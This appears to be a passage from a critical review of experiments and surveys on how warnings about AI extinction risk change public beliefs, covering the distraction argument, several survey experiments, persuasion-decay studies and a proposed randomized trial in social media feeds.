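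Career choice is harder to correct for. Hope can draw people into the field as easily as fear can, and pollsters can't adjust for either by weighting the answers, because everyone in an expert sample has already chosen to work on AI.

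## Experiments on what exposure does to beliefs

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can choose at random who sees a warning. If enough people take part, those who see it and those who don't will be similar in age, politics and existing fears, so the warning is the most likely explanation for any difference in their answers afterwards.

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested the complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing.

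### The distraction argument

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essay in Noema warned that such talk could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from problems such as mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. According to the essay, work on these problems would also help against longer-term existential risks. Within a week of Coxon's thread, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) applied the distraction argument to data centres and weapons.

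In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to state the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms precisely enough to check it. In their version, such talk is a distraction because it increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

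Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk happens, whether that talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the concern about existential risk. Executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that such talk is a distraction, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased training data might greatly improve fairness without helping to prevent extinction.

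The examples show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

The argument applies differently to individuals and institutions. A voter can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on deepfakes, and funders and newsrooms also have limited money and staff. Survey experiments can test whether warnings reduce individual concern, but they provide little evidence about how institutions divide their time.

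### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody took part twice.

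Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

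The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would appear to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

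| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
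| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 people in every 100 moved up one point and nobody else changed. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly too, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In every group, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

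Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June with more people and found a slight rise. Calculated from their reported figures, the plausible range for the true effect in June runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as May's therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The two experiments also differed in design. In May, half the participants were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind.

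Separate ratings are a lenient test because a person can raise all of them. If people had to divide $10 between a charity that fights deepfakes and one that works on extinction, they might move money from one to the other after a warning, even if both problems seemed as serious as before. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but their published test relies mainly on ratings.

Participants also rated existential risks and immediate harms as having about the same impact if they occurred. Few harms could be as bad as human extinction, so people may not have taken the statements or the scale literally. The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary people dismiss present harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

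### Other warnings and other comparisons

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports a much smaller experiment, run shortly after Moltbook became known. The experiment randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either social networks for AI agents or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat and felt more anxious about it, mainly because heavy users of AI tools reacted strongly.

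An article about helpful uses of AI might calm people, so the difference between the groups could come partly from reassurance in one and not only from fear in the other. A third group that read about an unrelated topic would have separated these effects. The sample was also small. With about 85 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, and splitting the groups into heavy and light users weakens the comparison further.

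Even an irrelevant text can seem like a persuasive warning. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that*, a post from AI Impacts, describes four informal polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. One of the arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

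In the main poll of 500 people, the real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points. 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. Some of these changes came from the answer format. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice.

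Longer texts written to frighten can have a larger effect. Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope. Among readers of the frightening article, 9 percent gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2 percent in the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most.

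The dissertation used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the differences. It also acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then led a longer conversation in which he put counterarguments to Soares, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent.

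The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
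|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most because people who knew the arguments had already had a chance to react to them. But the 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people.

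The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question again an hour later, knowing what the speaker thought. The answers were anonymous, which should have reduced social pressure. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those whom Soares failed to convince were less likely to answer again, the results overstate his effect. Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey report, so he had an interest in the outcome.

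Before Soares spoke, the audience's median was already ten times the 5 percent from AI Impacts' survey of researchers. These people had chosen to attend, and they had also been told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The researchers' version didn't include that condition, which probably raised the audience's answers.

### Messengers, stories and rebuttals

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed seven news articles and videos to 350 Americans, 50 for each item. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by between 4 and 11 points. The largest rise followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for AI development to be shut down. Items from more widely trusted outlets, such as *The Economist*, tended to have a larger effect than those from Fox News. But each outlet carried a different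 story, so the stories may explain the difference. The study again had no control group.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals in July focus groups but not to conservatives. In August the organisers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants had never heard of, and it was much more persuasive. The organisers also rewrote other parts of the script and did not assign the two versions at random, so the account of the breach may not explain all of the difference.

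In AI Impacts' polls, the appeal to expert opinion did worst among the arguments. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the experts' estimate in the argument was about 5 percent, while the typical participant had started at 11 percent. Participants who started above 5 percent and trusted the experts therefore had a reason to lower their estimates. Accurate news about what researchers think could likewise make some of the public less alarmed.

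Those polls also include the closest thing to a trial of corrections. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In later rounds, the organisers removed the counterarguments, and more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The rounds were separate and the first had only 40 people, but the reversal suggests that a warning shown with its rebuttal can have the opposite effect from the warning alone. None of these studies tested how people respond to a correction after believing a false story, such as the one about the Air Force drone.

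Stories about one victim may raise concern about AI risks more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read about a risk, such as facial recognition errors or chemical weapons, presented through either one person's experience or statistics. Both versions increased concern, but the personal stories increased it more. Extinction is harder to present this way because it has no victims yet. However, the most compelling story was invented, and described a person poisoned by an AI-designed nerve agent.

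*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose repeatedly between short messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The test measured which messages people found most compelling, so it does not show that extinction messages leave beliefs unchanged. In AI Impacts' polls, people found an argument about music compelling without becoming much more worried about extinction.

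### How long the effects last

These studies mostly measured opinions within minutes of a single warning. The best evidence on whether the effects last comes from experiments on other political subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

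Much less of the effect remains after several months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after similar conversations. The effect of talking to an AI model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the average rise of 6.4 points at Harvard faded at either rate, less than 1 point would remain by the following winter.

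Repeated warnings might have longer-lasting effects, but the experiment that comes closest to testing repetition found little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot quietly argued one side of the debate over universal basic income whenever the subject arose over eight weeks. But only 44 percent of people in the eight-week group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. The researchers planned a later survey to see whether any change lasted but did not carry it out.

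### A trial in real feeds

Participants in most of these experiments had to read what the researchers gave them. On TikTok they could have skipped it, or seen a joke about it soon afterwards. They were also mostly volunteers or paid survey-takers, who may read more attentively than people scrolling through social media. Experiments that give people more choice don't always find an effect. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), nearly 9,000 people chose videos on a site resembling YouTube. Recommending more partisan videos had no detectable short-term polarising effect on their attitudes.

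Experiments in real feeds are possible. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes one in which some of 700 TikTok users switched off personalised recommendations for two weeks. A similar trial for AI catastrophe would have to add warnings to feeds, because most people see too few for removing them to make much difference. Existential risk received about 2 percent of views in Free Systems' sample, which contained only videos about AI. If videos about AI made up 5 percent of someone's feed, about one video in 1,000 would concern existential risk, and a person who watched 100 videos a day would see one about every ten days.

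Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to four groups for a month. One group would keep its usual feed, while each of the others would get two extra posts a day of one kind: warnings about catastrophe, rebuttals and corrections of such warnings, or posts about everyday uses of AI. Comparing the first and last of these three would show whether warnings change beliefs more than other posts about AI do. All participants would answer the same questions before the trial, at the end and eight weeks later, mixed with questions on other subjects to disguise the trial's purpose. Asking participants to divide a real donation between present and future dangers would be a better test of whether warnings distract from present dangers than asking them to rate each danger separately.

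The trial would need to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed to detect an effect is:

**People per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to be detected)²**

If estimates of the probability of extinction had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, the trial would need about 3,100 people per group, or 12,500 in total, to detect a difference of 2 points. Adjusting for each person's estimate before the trial could roughly halve that number, but dropouts would raise it again. Testing whether exposure widens the gap between experts and the public would require running the same trial on AI researchers, because their estimates might also change.

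Even this trial would miss effects that pass through other people. Someone in the warning group might frighten a friend in the group with the usual feed, which would make the two groups look more alike. And when a warning spreads as widely as Coxon's thread, it reaches nearly everyone through television, politicians and colleagues, so almost nobody is left to serve as a control group.
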